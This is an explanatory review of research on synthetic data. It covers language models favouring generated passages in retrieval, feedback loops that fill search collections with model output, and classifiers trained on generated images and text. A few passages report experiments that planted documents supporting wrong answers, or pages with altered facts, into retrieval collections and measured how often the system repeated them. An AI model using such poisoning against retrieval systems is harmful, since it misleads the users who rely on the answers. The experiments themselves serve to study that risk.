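One possible explanation is that the generated passage agrees with what the model learned in training. To test this, Tan, Sun and colleagues asked the models the same questions without passages and kept only those where the answer from memory differed from both passages' answers. Among the remaining Natural Questions items where only the Wikipedia passage was right, GPT-3.5 still gave the generated passage's wrong answer to 68% and the right answer to 13%. It gave its answer from memory to under 1%.

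The team suggests two other reasons. The first is that a passage written to answer a question tends to repeat its wording, whereas a Wikipedia passage may require the reader to recognise a synonym or draw an inference. On TriviaQA, word overlap with the question averaged 0.37 for the wrong generated passages and 0.18 for the right retrieved ones. The preference generally grew with this gap, but this is only a correlation because the team could not get the models to write dissimilar passages that still answered the question.

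The evidence for completeness is stronger because the team varied completeness directly. Retrieval systems usually cut articles into pieces of fixed length, so a retrieved passage may begin or end in the middle of an explanation. The team had the models write longer passages, then cut those to the same length. They measured the effect with DiffGR, the share of answers that follow the generated passage minus the share that follow the retrieved one, divided by the sum of the two, which ranges from −1 to +1. On Natural Questions, cutting the generated passages reduced DiffGR from 0.75 to 0.48 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.61 to 0.22 for Llama 2 13B. Cutting at the end of a sentence instead gave almost the same result, so the missing content seems to matter more than the broken sentence.

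A search engine would cut generated web pages into pieces just as it cuts human-written ones, so this part of the advantage would mostly disappear. However, a preference remained after the cuts.

### Choosing between descriptions

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, came closer to controlling for whether the text was true. They gave language models two descriptions of the same item, one human-written and one generated, and asked which item to recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, wrote the generated descriptions and made the choices. They showed each model every pair in both orders.

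For products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's text to a list of features, and the models wrote their descriptions from that list so that the facts would match. For papers, the models wrote an abstract from the full text. For films, they had only the title and year, so their summaries could contain different facts, including invented ones.

Thirteen research assistants provided a human baseline, and six of them judged each type of item. The table shows how often each group chose the item with the generated description.

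| Item | GPT-4's text, language models | GPT-4's text, people | GPT-3.5's text, language models | GPT-3.5's text, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

The gap is very large for products, moderate for papers and absent for films when GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries. Laurito and colleagues use the human figures to allow for quality, reasoning that people would also choose a better description. This baseline is rough because there were so few human judges. Some models also strongly tended to pick the first item, up to 73% of the time, which pulls their results towards 50% and may hide part of the preference.

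Recommending a product also differs from answering a factual question, which a passage's content can settle whatever its style. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reports that *LLMs Are Biased Evaluators but Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) found that models preferred their own text when prompts concerned style, but not when they had to answer from facts in retrieved passages.

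### Do models favour their own writing?

Żatuchin re-analysed the choices Laurito and colleagues collected, to see whether each model favoured its own descriptions over those of other models. On products, models chose their own text over the human version 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of item, the own-model advantage was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The data were probably sufficient to detect an advantage of five points, but not one of two or three. The models' preference therefore seems to be largely for generated text in general. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the question bears on its business.

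In the conflict experiment, by contrast, DiffGR was 0.15 higher across the four models for a model's own passages than for other models' passages. Żatuchin suggests that this is because a model's own passage repeats the answer the model would give from memory. Results from Tan, Sun and colleagues count against this explanation. With GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B as both writers and readers, the own-model advantage barely changed on questions where the answer from memory matched neither passage. It went from 0.13 to about 0.12 on Natural Questions and stayed at 0.11 on TriviaQA. But each pair of models had a different set of questions, so these small differences are uncertain.

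### When generated passages improve answers

A generated passage can help if it contains a correct answer that search would otherwise miss. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) took 200 questions from each of four collections and had five language models answer each one without searching. They then added these answers to a collection of human-written text.

With generated passages added, the share of TriviaQA questions for which the keyword method BM25 found a right answer in its top five results rose from 62.5% to 82.0%. Final answers on TriviaQA also seemed to become more accurate, but on Natural Questions and PopQA accuracy fell with every retriever shown except BM25. Generated passages probably help most where the models can answer well without retrieval and the retriever is weak. Where the retriever already finds good passages, generated ones are more likely to displace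 them.

A system's operator can also add generated passages deliberately. In *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment* (2025), language models wrote relevant documents that retrievers ranked near the top. The paper also checked how well documents in the original collection supported the new ones, which helps guard against adding false passages.

### Feeding answers back into the collection

Chen and colleagues then repeated their experiment in rounds. In each round, the system retrieved five passages per question, five language models answered from them, and the answers were added to the collection. After ten rounds, in each of the four question sets, less than 10% of the top 50 results were human-written. The share of questions with a right answer in the top five results had fallen since the first round by an average of 21.4% on Natural Questions and 19.4% on PopQA, but the accuracy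 of the final answers hardly changed.

An invented example shows how retrieval can get worse while answer accuracy stays the same. Suppose a system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and its top five results include a right answer for all 60 and for 20 of the other 40. Retrieval then succeeds for 80% of questions. If the system's 40 wrong answers are added to the collection and fill the top results for those questions, retrieval success drops to 60%, but the system still answers 60 questions correctly. The same split appeared in the simulation, where by round ten the results almost always contained the right answer to questions the models got right and almost never to those they got wrong. The loss would matter if someone read the sources to check an answer, or if a better model could have used the displaced passages.

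In a variant with BM25, the team replaced the language models with more capable ones over the ten rounds:

| Measure | Natural Questions, round 1 | Natural Questions, round 10 | WebQuestions, round 1 | WebQuestions, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written share of top five results | 77.7% | 5.8% | 87.0% | 19.2% |
| Right answer in top 20 results | 68.5% | 47.5% | 66.0% | 58.5% |
| Final answer right | 29.5% | 33.7% | 35.5% | 44.2% |

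The final answers improved, which the team attributes to the better models, while retrieval got worse.

The simulation's design partly explains why human writing disappeared. By round ten of the main simulation, the collection contained 50 generated documents for each question, all written specifically to answer it. These could fill the top 50 even if the retriever had no preference for generated text. The simulation also added no new human writing.

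The models' answers in this loop can be right or wrong. A further variant shows the effect of false passages more directly. The team chose one wrong answer per question and had the five models write documents supporting it. These documents replaced the models' own answers in the first round. Both retrieval and answer accuracy fell well below their levels in the main simulation. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the system gave the planted answer more often than the right one. It recovered slightly over the ten rounds, but the planted answers persisted.

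### Accuracy as the generated share rises

Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured accuracy at several levels of pollution with newer models. They took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and ten web pages per question from Google. In each of 20 rounds, they added one generated page per question, raising the generated share from zero to 67%. GPT-5-nano, a small model, wrote the pages and the answers, and the larger GPT-5-mini judged whether the answers were right.

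In one version, the generator combined the original pages into articles designed to rank well in search. In the other, it wrote new articles and replaced facts in them with plausible errors. The table shows answer accuracy at each generated share. The last column shows the generated share of the top ten results at the end.

| Generated pages | Ranking method | 0% | 33% | 50% | 67% | Generated share of top ten |
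|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-optimised | BM25 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 69.1% | 67.7% | 81.0% |
| Search-optimised | GPT-5-nano | 68.4% | 70.2% | 70.9% | 70.2% | 80.0% |
| Misleading | BM25 | 68.2% | 67.9% | 66.8% | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Misleading | GPT-5-nano | 68.4% | 66.6% | 69.0% | 67.9% | 0.1% |

The bottom row shows roughly how much these figures vary by chance. Almost no misleading pages reached the top ten, so the model answered from nearly the same ten original pages every time, yet its accuracy ranged from 66.6% to 69.0%. Most of the other changes are no bigger than this 2.4-point range. Yu and colleagues report that misleading pages reduced accuracy when BM25 ranked the pages, but that drop, 2.6 points, is only slightly larger.

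The pages also differed in accuracy, which the study did not control for. GPT-5-mini judged 52% of the original pages correct, compared with 67% of the search-optimised pages and 38% of the misleading ones. The search-optimised pages were more accurate but did not clearly improve the answers, probably because they drew on the originals and added little new information.

The misleading pages did far less harm than Chen and colleagues' planted answers. GPT-5-nano almost never cited the misleading pages, and it may be better at rejecting false text than the models of 2023. The attacks also differed, because Chen and colleagues planted the same wrong answer in several documents, while the altered facts in the later study may have varied between pages and contradicted each other. Neither study shows how a recent model would handle many generated pages that agree on a false claim.

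### Loss of variety with recent models

Researchers can use questions without a single right answer to study loss of diversity separately from falsehood. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) used 1,019 such questions, including which Twitch streamers are the best, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A model answered from web pages, then expanded an answer into an article that was among its sources in the next round. The simulations ran for up to 10, 20 or 30 rounds, depending on how quickly these articles could replace the original pages.

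In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. In the Twitch example, GPT-5.2 at first named some streamers in only a few of its ten answers. After five rounds, each streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none. Repeated runs ended with different lists, so chance partly determined which streamers remained. The answers did not converge in a control without self-written articles.

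Druck and Smith, who work for the marketing company Graphite, also found that the models cited articles they had generated themselves more often than the original pages, even after allowing for quality. Druck and Smith interpret this as a preference for the model's own answer and style. Another possible reason is that each generated article answers the exact question in the prompt, which few web pages do. That advantage resembles the similarity effect that Tan, Sun and colleagues found.

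### Simulated loops and live systems

The loops above are simulations, and their speed depends on how many answers return to the collection as new pages. Druck and Smith also collected the pages that ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews cited in January 2026, and a detector classified a substantial share of them as generated or mixed. Live systems therefore already answer from generated pages, but this doesn't show whether doing so has made their answers less accurate or less varied.

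Recommender systems, which suggest articles or products, could develop a similar loop through clicks. If a recommender shows generated items more often, people click on them more often, and training on those clicks may make the next version favour generated items further. Huang and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues (2025) on source preference in recommendation, and warn that such loops could amplify generated text. As with search, the strength of the loop would depend on whether developers correct for people being able to click only on what they are shown.

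## Training on synthetic images for use on photographs

Some developers train models on generated images because photographs are scarce, private or expensive to label, even though the finished model will only be used on photographs. On ImageNet, networks trained this way have scored between 4 and 37 percentage points lower than networks trained on photographs. The gap depends heavily on how much the generator learned from photographs like those in the test.

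### Replicas of ImageNet

The standard experiment replaces a labelled set of training photographs with the same number of generated images per category. The category named in the prompt becomes each image's label. Researchers train a network from scratch on the generated images alone, test it on real photographs, and compare it with a network trained on the original set.

Sariyildiz, Alahari and colleagues (2022), in *Fake it till you make it*, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate images for all 1,000 ImageNet categories, prompting it with only each category's name and dictionary definition. Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification*, first fine-tuned Google's generator Imagen on the ImageNet training photographs. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Fake*, did the same with Stable Diffusion 1.5. All three teams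 trained a ResNet-50 on about 1.3 million images.

| Study | Generator fine-tuned on ImageNet | Accuracy after training on the replica | Accuracy after training on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sariyildiz and colleagues | no | 42.9% | 76.1% to 80.1% |
| Azizi and colleagues | yes | 69.2% | 73.1% |
| Yuan and colleagues | yes | 70.9% | 79.6% |

The last column varies because the training recipes differ, so the gap within each row is more informative than the accuracies. The small gap of 3.9 points in the second row comes from a simplified recipe. When Azizi and colleagues trained 11 other network configurations with their usual recipes, the gap was 6.2 to 8.4 points.

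Accuracy rose as the generator received more information from the ImageNet photographs. In results collected by Yuan and colleagues, a method that took its prompts from captions of those photographs reached 54.1%, above the replica made from category names and below the fine-tuned ones. Their own method also started each image from an encoded photograph instead of pure noise. On a 100-category version of ImageNet, this step alone raised accuracy from 66.0% to 76.3%, while fine-tuning alone raised it to 73.3%. Such a replica is partly made of altered photographs, so a clinic without photographs could not make one.

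A clinic with private photographs could fine-tune a generator on them and share only the synthetic images, but those images might still reveal whose photographs were used. Yuan and colleagues tested this with an attack that tries to identify which photographs were in the training data. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack reportedly found 0.01% of the photographs when the classifier had trained on them directly and 0.001% when it had trained on synthetic images. Random guessing would find 0.1%, so the attack failed in both cases and the comparison provides little evidence about privacy.

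All the generators in the table date from 2022. Images from newer generators can still be a poor substitute for photographs. ResNet-50, for example, lost accuracy after fine-tuning on *GenSyn10*.

### Better results on some shifted tests

Yuan and colleagues also generated larger replicas and tested the networks on four variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-v2 contains new photographs similar to the originals, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 misclassified.

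| Training data | Ordinary test | ImageNet-v2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 79.6% | 74.7% | 28.1% | 39.4% | 8.1% |
| Synthetic, same size | 70.9% | 67.2% | 21.9% | 35.4% | 4.5% |
| Synthetic, 5 times the size | 74.5% | 71.1% | 27.8% | 39.7% | 9.4% |
| Synthetic, 10 times the size | 76.0% | 73.0% | 29.2% | 41.0% | 11.3% |

Training on the largest replica gave better results than training on photographs on three of the four variants, but scored 3.6 points lower on the ordinary test. Two of those variants consist mostly of artwork, though, and Stable Diffusion's web-scraped training data included artwork. The gains may therefore come from what the generator had already learned about drawings.

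Results from Sariyildiz and colleagues support this explanation. On the 100-category version, prompts with only the category name sometimes produced illustrations, for example of pirate ships. Adding definitions to the prompts made the images more photographic. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose slightly, from 63.5% to 64.8%, but accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 64.2% to 51.4%.

The result on ImageNet-A needs a different explanation, because that set contains photographs. The way they were selected puts a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs at a disadvantage, much as the selection of ImageNet-D did for the models involved. Photographs were still the better training data on ImageNet-v2, the only variant without artwork or such selection.

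### Features and labels

A network trained on synthetic images can learn useful features even if it often mislabels photographs. Sariyildiz and colleagues tested this by freezing everything except the final layer, which they retrained on photographs from ten other datasets. The network trained on the synthetic replica averaged 68.4% accuracy, compared with 65.7% and 66.5% for two networks trained on ImageNet photographs.

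The paper's best synthetic-trained network reached 70.4% on ImageNet when its final layer was trained on ImageNet photographs. If this is the network in the table, it reached only 42.9% without any photographs. Much of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from how the final layer maps features to labels. A developer with some labelled photographs may get better results by training that layer on them than by training entirely on generated images.

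### What generated training sets lose

Some generated images have the wrong label. When Sariyildiz and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a "papillon", which in ImageNet is a breed of dog, it generated butterflies. Adding "toy spaniel" to the prompt fixed the problem. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Images for Model Training ... for Now*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured such errors by running a strong ImageNet classifier on 50 generated images per category, and called its average F1 score "recognisability". A low score may also mean that the classifier fails on unfamiliar but correct images, so a person should check a sample.

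Correctly labelled images can still be too alike. Fan and colleagues measured diversity by extracting features from each image and calculating how widely they spread within a category. The spread depends partly on the guidance scale, which controls how strictly the generator follows the prompt. A high guidance scale makes the object clearer but the images more alike.

Sariyildiz and colleagues lowered the guidance scale, which controls how closely the generator follows its prompt, from 7.5 to 2. This raised accuracy on the full ImageNet test from 26.2% to 42.9%. Some of the new images were less realistic, but the set was more varied. Fan and colleagues tested 54 combinations of generator, prompt and guidance scale, and found that training worked poorly if the images were either too hard to recognise or too alike.

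An average measure of diversity can miss the loss of unusual cases. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this loss by dividing the real images in each category into two groups. Within each category, images that were the nearest neighbour of at least one other image went into the typical group, and the rest went into the varied group.

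For example, suppose that A and B are each other's nearest neighbours, B is also the nearest neighbour of C and D, and D is the nearest neighbour of E. Then A, B and D are typical, while C and E are varied. In the datasets studied, each group contained about half of the images. Generated images resembled the typical group more closely, and classifiers did worse on the varied group. But the varied group is too large to count as rare. Measuring performance on rare cases, such as animals half hidden by branches, requires test photographs of those cases.

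Generators also lose fine detail, which matters most when categories differ only slightly. Yuan and colleagues found that training on synthetic images lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on ten easily distinguished categories and by 17.2 points on bird species. The datasets also differ in size, so detail may not explain the whole difference. Results from Azizi and colleagues also suggest that detail matters. Their accuracy was 65.0% with images generated at 256 × 256 pixels and 69.2% with images generated at 1024 × 1024, even though they shrank the larger images to 256 × 256 before training.

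### Variety without realism

Training images don't have to look realistic if they vary enough. In *SynthSeg*, Billot, Greve and colleagues (2023) trained a network on simulated brain scans to outline the brain's structures. They made each scan from a map of these structures, giving every structure a random brightness and varying the shape, resolution and noise. Many of the simulated scans looked unlike any real one, but the network worked on six types of real scan, including CT, without retraining.

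These scans are simulated rather than synthetic, but they illustrate why coverage can matter more than realism. If the training data include almost every possible contrast, an unfamiliar scanner is less likely to produce an image outside their range. The map also guarantees correct labels, unlike a text prompt.

Random variation helps only if it leaves the correct answer unchanged. The position of a brain structure doesn't depend on its brightness in the scan, so SynthSeg can randomise brightness. But wing colour may distinguish one bird species from another, so randomising it would remove information that the classifier needs.

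### Adding more synthetic images

Generating more images is easy, so researchers have asked whether quantity can make up for these losses. Fan and colleagues trained classifiers on between 125,000 and 4 million synthetic images and found that the loss L on real photographs followed a power law in the number of images D:

L ∝ (1/D)ᵏ.

A larger k means extra images help more. Ten times as many images would cut the loss by 37% with k = 0.2, but by 21% with k = 0.1. For ImageNet classifiers, k was smaller for synthetic images than for photographs, even with the best prompts and settings. Fan and colleagues attribute this mainly to concepts the image generators can't generate. Synthetic images scaled better for categories the generators produced well, and on the sketch and rendition tests.

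The gap in k was smaller for CLIP, which learns from captions instead of fixed categories. For classifiers, the power law stopped holding beyond about 4 million images. The team suspects that the network was too small to benefit from more data, since a larger one followed the law up to 8 million.

Adding more synthetic images can't make up for content the generator never generates. Sariyildiz and colleagues increased their 100-category synthetic replica tenfold, which raised accuracy from 64.8% to 72.4%. Increasing it fiftyfold raised accuracy to just 73.3%, far below the 87.4% from training on photographs. Yuan and colleagues did get higher accuracy than training on photographs for 100 categories, using a replica 6.5 times the size of the original, but their generator had been fine-tuned on photographs of those categories.

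### Photographs from the generator's training set

A developer who needs training images can generate them or, with access to the large collection of real images the generator learned from, search that collection directly. *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compared these options using Stable Diffusion 1.5, which learned from LAION-2B, a web-scraped collection of captioned images. The model's output can't contain more information about LAION-2B than LAION-2B itself does.

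Earlier studies compared training on synthetic images of the test categories with training on general collections of real images. One found that a model trained on such synthetic images could beat CLIP trained on all of LAION-2B. But the synthetic images differed from the real ones in two ways, since they were both generated and chosen for the task. Retrieving real images of the same categories removes the second difference.

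Geng and colleagues found these images by searching captions for category names or by comparing CLIP embeddings. They removed duplicates of test images, then fine-tuned a CLIP model on either the retrieved images or an equal number of generated ones. Accuracy on aircraft recognition was 64.9% before fine-tuning, 68.7% after training on 139,000 generated images and 82.7% after training on the same number of retrieved images. The generated images therefore gave about a fifth as much improvement as images retrieved from the generator's own training data.

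Retrieved images matched or beat generated ones on all five tasks. The result also held for other versions of Stable Diffusion and for mixtures of real and synthetic images. On three of the tasks, fine-tuning on generated images sometimes made the model worse than before. The team attributes the gap partly to artefacts such as blur and partly to distortion of the details that distinguish one category from another.

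Despite this result, a generator could be the better source in some cases. It might combine familiar objects in ways not found in the collection, and a network might learn more easily from those combinations. Retrieval is impossible when the collection is private, and of little use when it contains few relevant images. Geng and colleagues cite a medical study in which images from a generator adapted to real medical scans worked better than images retrieved from LAION.

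### Mixing photographs and synthetic images

Many developers have some photographs and want to know how many synthetic images to add. Azizi and colleagues added increasing numbers to ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs and measured a ResNet-50's accuracy:

| Synthetic images added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 76.4% |
| 1.2 million | 78.1% |
| 2.4 million | 77.5% |
| 3.6 million | 76.8% |
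| 4.8 million | 76.3% |
| 10.8 million | 73.7% |

Accuracy was highest with equal numbers of synthetic images and photographs. With more than about four synthetic images per photograph, it was lower than with photographs alone. With images of only 64 × 64 pixels, though, accuracy kept rising up to nine synthetic images per photograph. Azizi and colleagues suggest that small photographs contain less information, so synthetic images can add more.

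This rise and fall reflects a trade between variance and bias. Variance is error that comes from having a small, accidental sample of photographs. Bias is error that persists however much data there is, here because the generator is slightly wrong. Suppose that a team estimates a quantity from a few photographs, with a variance of 4, and that a generator gives an answer with no variance but a squared bias of 1. If the team gives the generator's answer a weight of λ, the expected squared error is

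4(1 − λ)² + λ².

The error is 4 with photographs alone (λ = 0), 1 with the generator alone (λ = 1), and 0.8 at the best weight, λ = 0.8. With ten times as many photographs, the variance falls to 0.4 and the best weight to about 0.29, so a team with more photographs should rely less on the generator.

*Beyond Real Data* extends this reasoning to models trained on a mixture, with λ as the weight of synthetic data in the training loss. Its bound has the form

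expected error ≲ best possible error + λ × c × W + (1 − λ) × S.

Here c is a constant, W is the Wasserstein distance between real and synthetic data, and ≲ means the bound omits constant factors. S limits how much the trained model can depend on which photographs are in the training set. It shrinks as the number of photographs or the weight λ grows. Raising λ reduces the last term but makes any mismatch between real and synthetic data add more to the bound, so the bound is U-shaped in λ. If the generator is perfect, W is zero and the best λ is 1.

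For kernel regression, a simpler model, the paper also derives how the best number of synthetic examples grows with the number of real ones. In one setting, when the number of real examples grows tenfold, the best number of synthetic ones grows only about 5.7-fold, so the best synthetic share falls, as in the example above.

A U-shaped upper bound doesn't prove that the actual error is U-shaped. The team derived the U-shaped bound by treating the synthetic data as unlimited, which ignores its sampling noise. A more conventional analysis gave a looser bound, which was lowest with either no synthetic data or an unlimited amount.

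### Tests on brain scans and CIFAR-10

In its clearest test, *Beyond Real Data* trained a network to outline lesions in brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. The training data combined 100 real scans with synthetic slices from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The ratio varied from 0.25 to 8 synthetic slices per real one. As it increased, the error on real scans fell and then rose, and was lowest at a ratio of about 2. Adding more real scans instead reduced the error throughout.

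Stopping the generator early left its images noisier and less like real scans. The U-shaped curve became sharper and the best ratio smaller, as the theory predicts. But the generator had learned from the remaining scans from the same source, which were part of a collection of more than 200,000. A hospital with only 100 scans would probably have a much worse generator, so it should add fewer synthetic images.

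The CIFAR-10 test supports the theory less directly. The team trained a small classifier on 500 photographs and trained the generator on separate photographs. With the best generator, accuracy kept rising as they added synthetic images. With poorer generators, it levelled off or fell. This fits the prediction that a good generator raises the best ratio, but the results for the best generator showed no U-shaped curve within the range tested.

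The paper recommends one to two synthetic images per real one, and notes that researchers can use its formula to choose a ratio without a series of training runs. For the brain scans, the formula gave 1.96, close to the observed 2. After the team rescaled the data to unit variance, a routine step that doesn't change the images' content, the formula gave 0.12. The close match may therefore be a coincidence that depends on the data's original scale, so it is safer to train with a few different ratios and compare the results on held-out photographs.

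The same experiments covered a change of scan provider. Synthetic scans resembling the new provider's helped considerably, but when the generator was poor, extra real scans from the old provider could help more.

### Selecting images after generation

A developer can generate more images than needed and keep the most useful ones, rather than changing the generator or the ratio. Liu, Liang and colleagues rank synthetic images by fidelity and diversity, which count equally by default. Fidelity is the synthetic image's similarity to a real image. Diversity is higher when the synthetic image and a more typical image lie on opposite sides of that real image. The method selects images separately for the typical and varied groups described above, so that typical images can't fill the whole training set.

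On CIFAR-10, 300,000 selected images gave 95% accuracy, for which random selection needed about 500,000. On ImageNet, the team fine-tuned pretrained networks on a million images from EDM2, a generator trained on ImageNet:

| Selection method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.9% | 78.5% |
| Best match between image and label, by CLIP | 62.6% | 72.4% |
| Fidelity and diversity | 73.1% | 79.0% |

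The new method gained about a point or less over random selection. A common filter, which keeps the images that CLIP rates as the best match for their label, did much worse than no filter. Liu, Liang and colleagues found that the CLIP filter favours typical images, which generators already produce too often.

This finding is also relevant to the retrieval comparison, because Geng and colleagues used CLIP to keep the best-matching 30% of both their generated and retrieved images. The filter may have hurt the generated set more if that set was less varied to begin with. Repeating the comparison without filtering would show how much of the gap the filter caused.

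The best balance between fidelity and diversity depends on the generator and the size of the training set. With an older generator that often made poor images, Liu, Liang and colleagues got the best results by selecting images almost entirely for fidelity. Diversity mattered more with better generators and larger training sets, since another clear picture of a typical horse adds little to a set that already has thousands.

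Selection also helped with images from a generator already fine-tuned for outlining objects. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 15,000 images raised the overlap between predicted and correct outlines by 0.3 points without selection and by 1.1 points with it. But the method needs real images for reference, and it can only choose among the images the generator makes.

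## Training on synthetic text for use on human writing

A company that wants to sort customer messages but has few labelled ones can ask a language model to write thousands of examples for each label. On human-written test sets, classifiers trained on such examples have scored from 39 percentage points below to 8 points above classifiers trained on human writing. Developers also use synthetic text on a much larger scale in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict the next token.

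### From news topics to humour

For *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2023), Li, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 3,000 examples per label for ten tasks. In the zero-shot setting, the prompt specified only the kind of text, the label and a word limit. In the few-shot setting, it also included a few human-written examples, drawn from a tenth of the original training data. They trained classifiers on equal numbers of human-written and generated examples, then tested them all on human-written text.

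The table shows the accuracy of the classifiers built on BERT. The last column gives Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how well crowd workers agreed when they labelled a sample of the test texts (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

| Task | Human-written training data | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 95.3% | 89.3% | 91.6% | 0.51 |
| Relation between two things in a sentence | 98.6% | 92.7% | 96.4% | 0.43 |
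| Film review sentiment | 87.6% | 81.5% | 81.2% | 0.19 |
| Text-message spam | 98.8% | 95.1% | 94.8% | 0.27 |
| Emotion on Reddit | 94.6% | 74.4% | 82.0% | 0.30 |
| Irony in tweets | 73.9% | 63.6% | 81.9% | 0.03 |
| Emotion in tweets | 81.1% | 64.5% | 69.1% | 0.17 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 90.3% | 51.2% | 64.8% | 0.01 |
| Financial sentiment | 84.6% | 60.7% | 74.2% | −0.03 |
| Humour | 97.0% | 61.7% | 87.0% | 0.06 |

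Li and colleagues also asked 54 crowd workers to compare pairs of tasks and choose the more objective one. The first four tasks in the table ranked as the most objective. Zero-shot training lowered scores by an average of about 5 points on those four and 24 points on the other six. The team calls the gap on the objective tasks remarkably small, but it looks larger as an error rate, which rose from 1.2% to 4.9% for spam.

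The team concludes that synthetic text works less well for subjective tasks, but the humour and sarcasm results may have another cause. A classifier trained on human writing matched 97% of the humour labels, although crowd workers hardly agreed on which texts were funny. The labels may therefore reflect something easier for a classifier to learn than humour, such as each text's source. The sarcasm headlines, for instance, come from a few chosen news sources, and GPT-3.5 would not reproduce their style without seeing examples. Adding human examples to the prompt raised accuracy on humour by 25 points, which fits this explanation, but the examples also made the generated text more varied, which could also explain the gain.

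The evidence for the effect of subjectivity is better within individual tasks. In eight of the ten tasks, classifiers trained on zero-shot text were more accurate on the texts whose labels people agreed on. Classifiers trained on human writing usually showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

Irony was the only task where generated examples gave better results than human-written ones, and only in the few-shot setting. Li and colleagues suggest that language models may be as good as people at this kind of creative writing. A developer who has human examples to put in a prompt should compare a classifier trained on the generated text with one trained directly on those examples.

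### Newer generators

More recent language models have not closed the gap. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) used four open models to generate training sets for four tasks, then tested the trained models on human writing. Sentiment has five levels, from very negative to very positive. The emotion score measures the overlap between predicted and correct labels, since a tweet can express several emotions. The last column covers dependency parsing, the task of working out how the words in a sentence depend on each other.

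| Source of training text | Sentiment | Emotions in tweets | Parts of speech | Dependency parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.1 | 59.0 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.3 | 38.4 | 80.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.4 | 40.8 | 82.2 | 8.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 43.0 | 26.4 | 71.9 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7 | 38.6 | – | – |

The dashes mark tasks where a model's output was too badly formatted to use. The parsing scores are low largely because the generators could not label their own sentences correctly, and the team had to repair the structure in about 28% of cases. Such labelling errors are less likely to explain the 15-to-20-point gap on sentiment, where the generator only has to write a review that matches a given label. These generators are fairly small, and a larger model might do better.

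Lago and colleagues also recorded how much probability a classifier gave to each example's correct label during training. Most of the synthetic sentiment and emotion sets were easier to learn than the human-written ones. Training on only the easiest third of the human-written sentiment examples gave 56.5% accuracy, almost as high as training on the full set. Training on the easiest third of the synthetic ones gave between 17.6% and 38.6%. Guessing among the five labels would give about 20%, so the easiest synthetic examples may have included almost no examples of some labels.

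The gap between synthetic and human data can be small. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026), a study of classification in many languages, reports a difference of at most 2% for Gemma and Qwen models, though the difference was larger in its main experiments. The paper notes that the Gemma and Qwen models benefited less from additional examples, so the small gap may partly mean that neither kind of data helped much.

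### Why a synthetic test set can mislead

Suppose a phone company trains a classifier on generated customer messages and sets some aside for testing. The classifier could score well on that test but badly on real messages.

Generated messages tend to be cleaner and more explicit than real ones. A prompt for a complaint might produce "I am extremely frustrated that my internet has been down for three days", while a real customer writes "day 3. still nothing. cheers". A classifier that relies on words such as "frustrated" will do well on a generated test set, because the complaints there contain the same words. It will miss the real complaint, and might treat "cheers" as a sign of satisfaction.

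The label can also leak from the prompt into the text. If the prompt asks for messages from customers who want to cancel, most of them will probably contain the word "cancel". Suppose that 95% do, and that no other generated message does. A classifier that checks only for this word is then right on 97.5% of a generated test set with equal numbers of cancellation requests and other messages. Now suppose that the word appears in 40% of real cancellation requests, because many people write things like "how do i get out of this contract", and in 10% of other real messages, such as complaints that an engineer cancelled a visit. With the same equal split, the classifier is right on (40 + 90)/2 = 65% of real messages.

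Synthetic text often lacks rare phrasings altogether. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of ordinary messages but on only half of those with heavy slang, spelling mistakes or a mixture of languages. If such messages make up a fifth of real traffic, its overall accuracy on that traffic is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. On a synthetic test set without them, its accuracy would be 95%. This is the coverage problem from the theory section, where the missing cases were animals hidden by branches.

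Repetition can inflate the test score further, since a near-copy of a training message may end up in the test set. Lago and colleagues discarded so many near-duplicates that they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as much text as they needed. Li and colleagues found that human-written examples were generally the most varied, followed by few-shot and then zero-shot ones.

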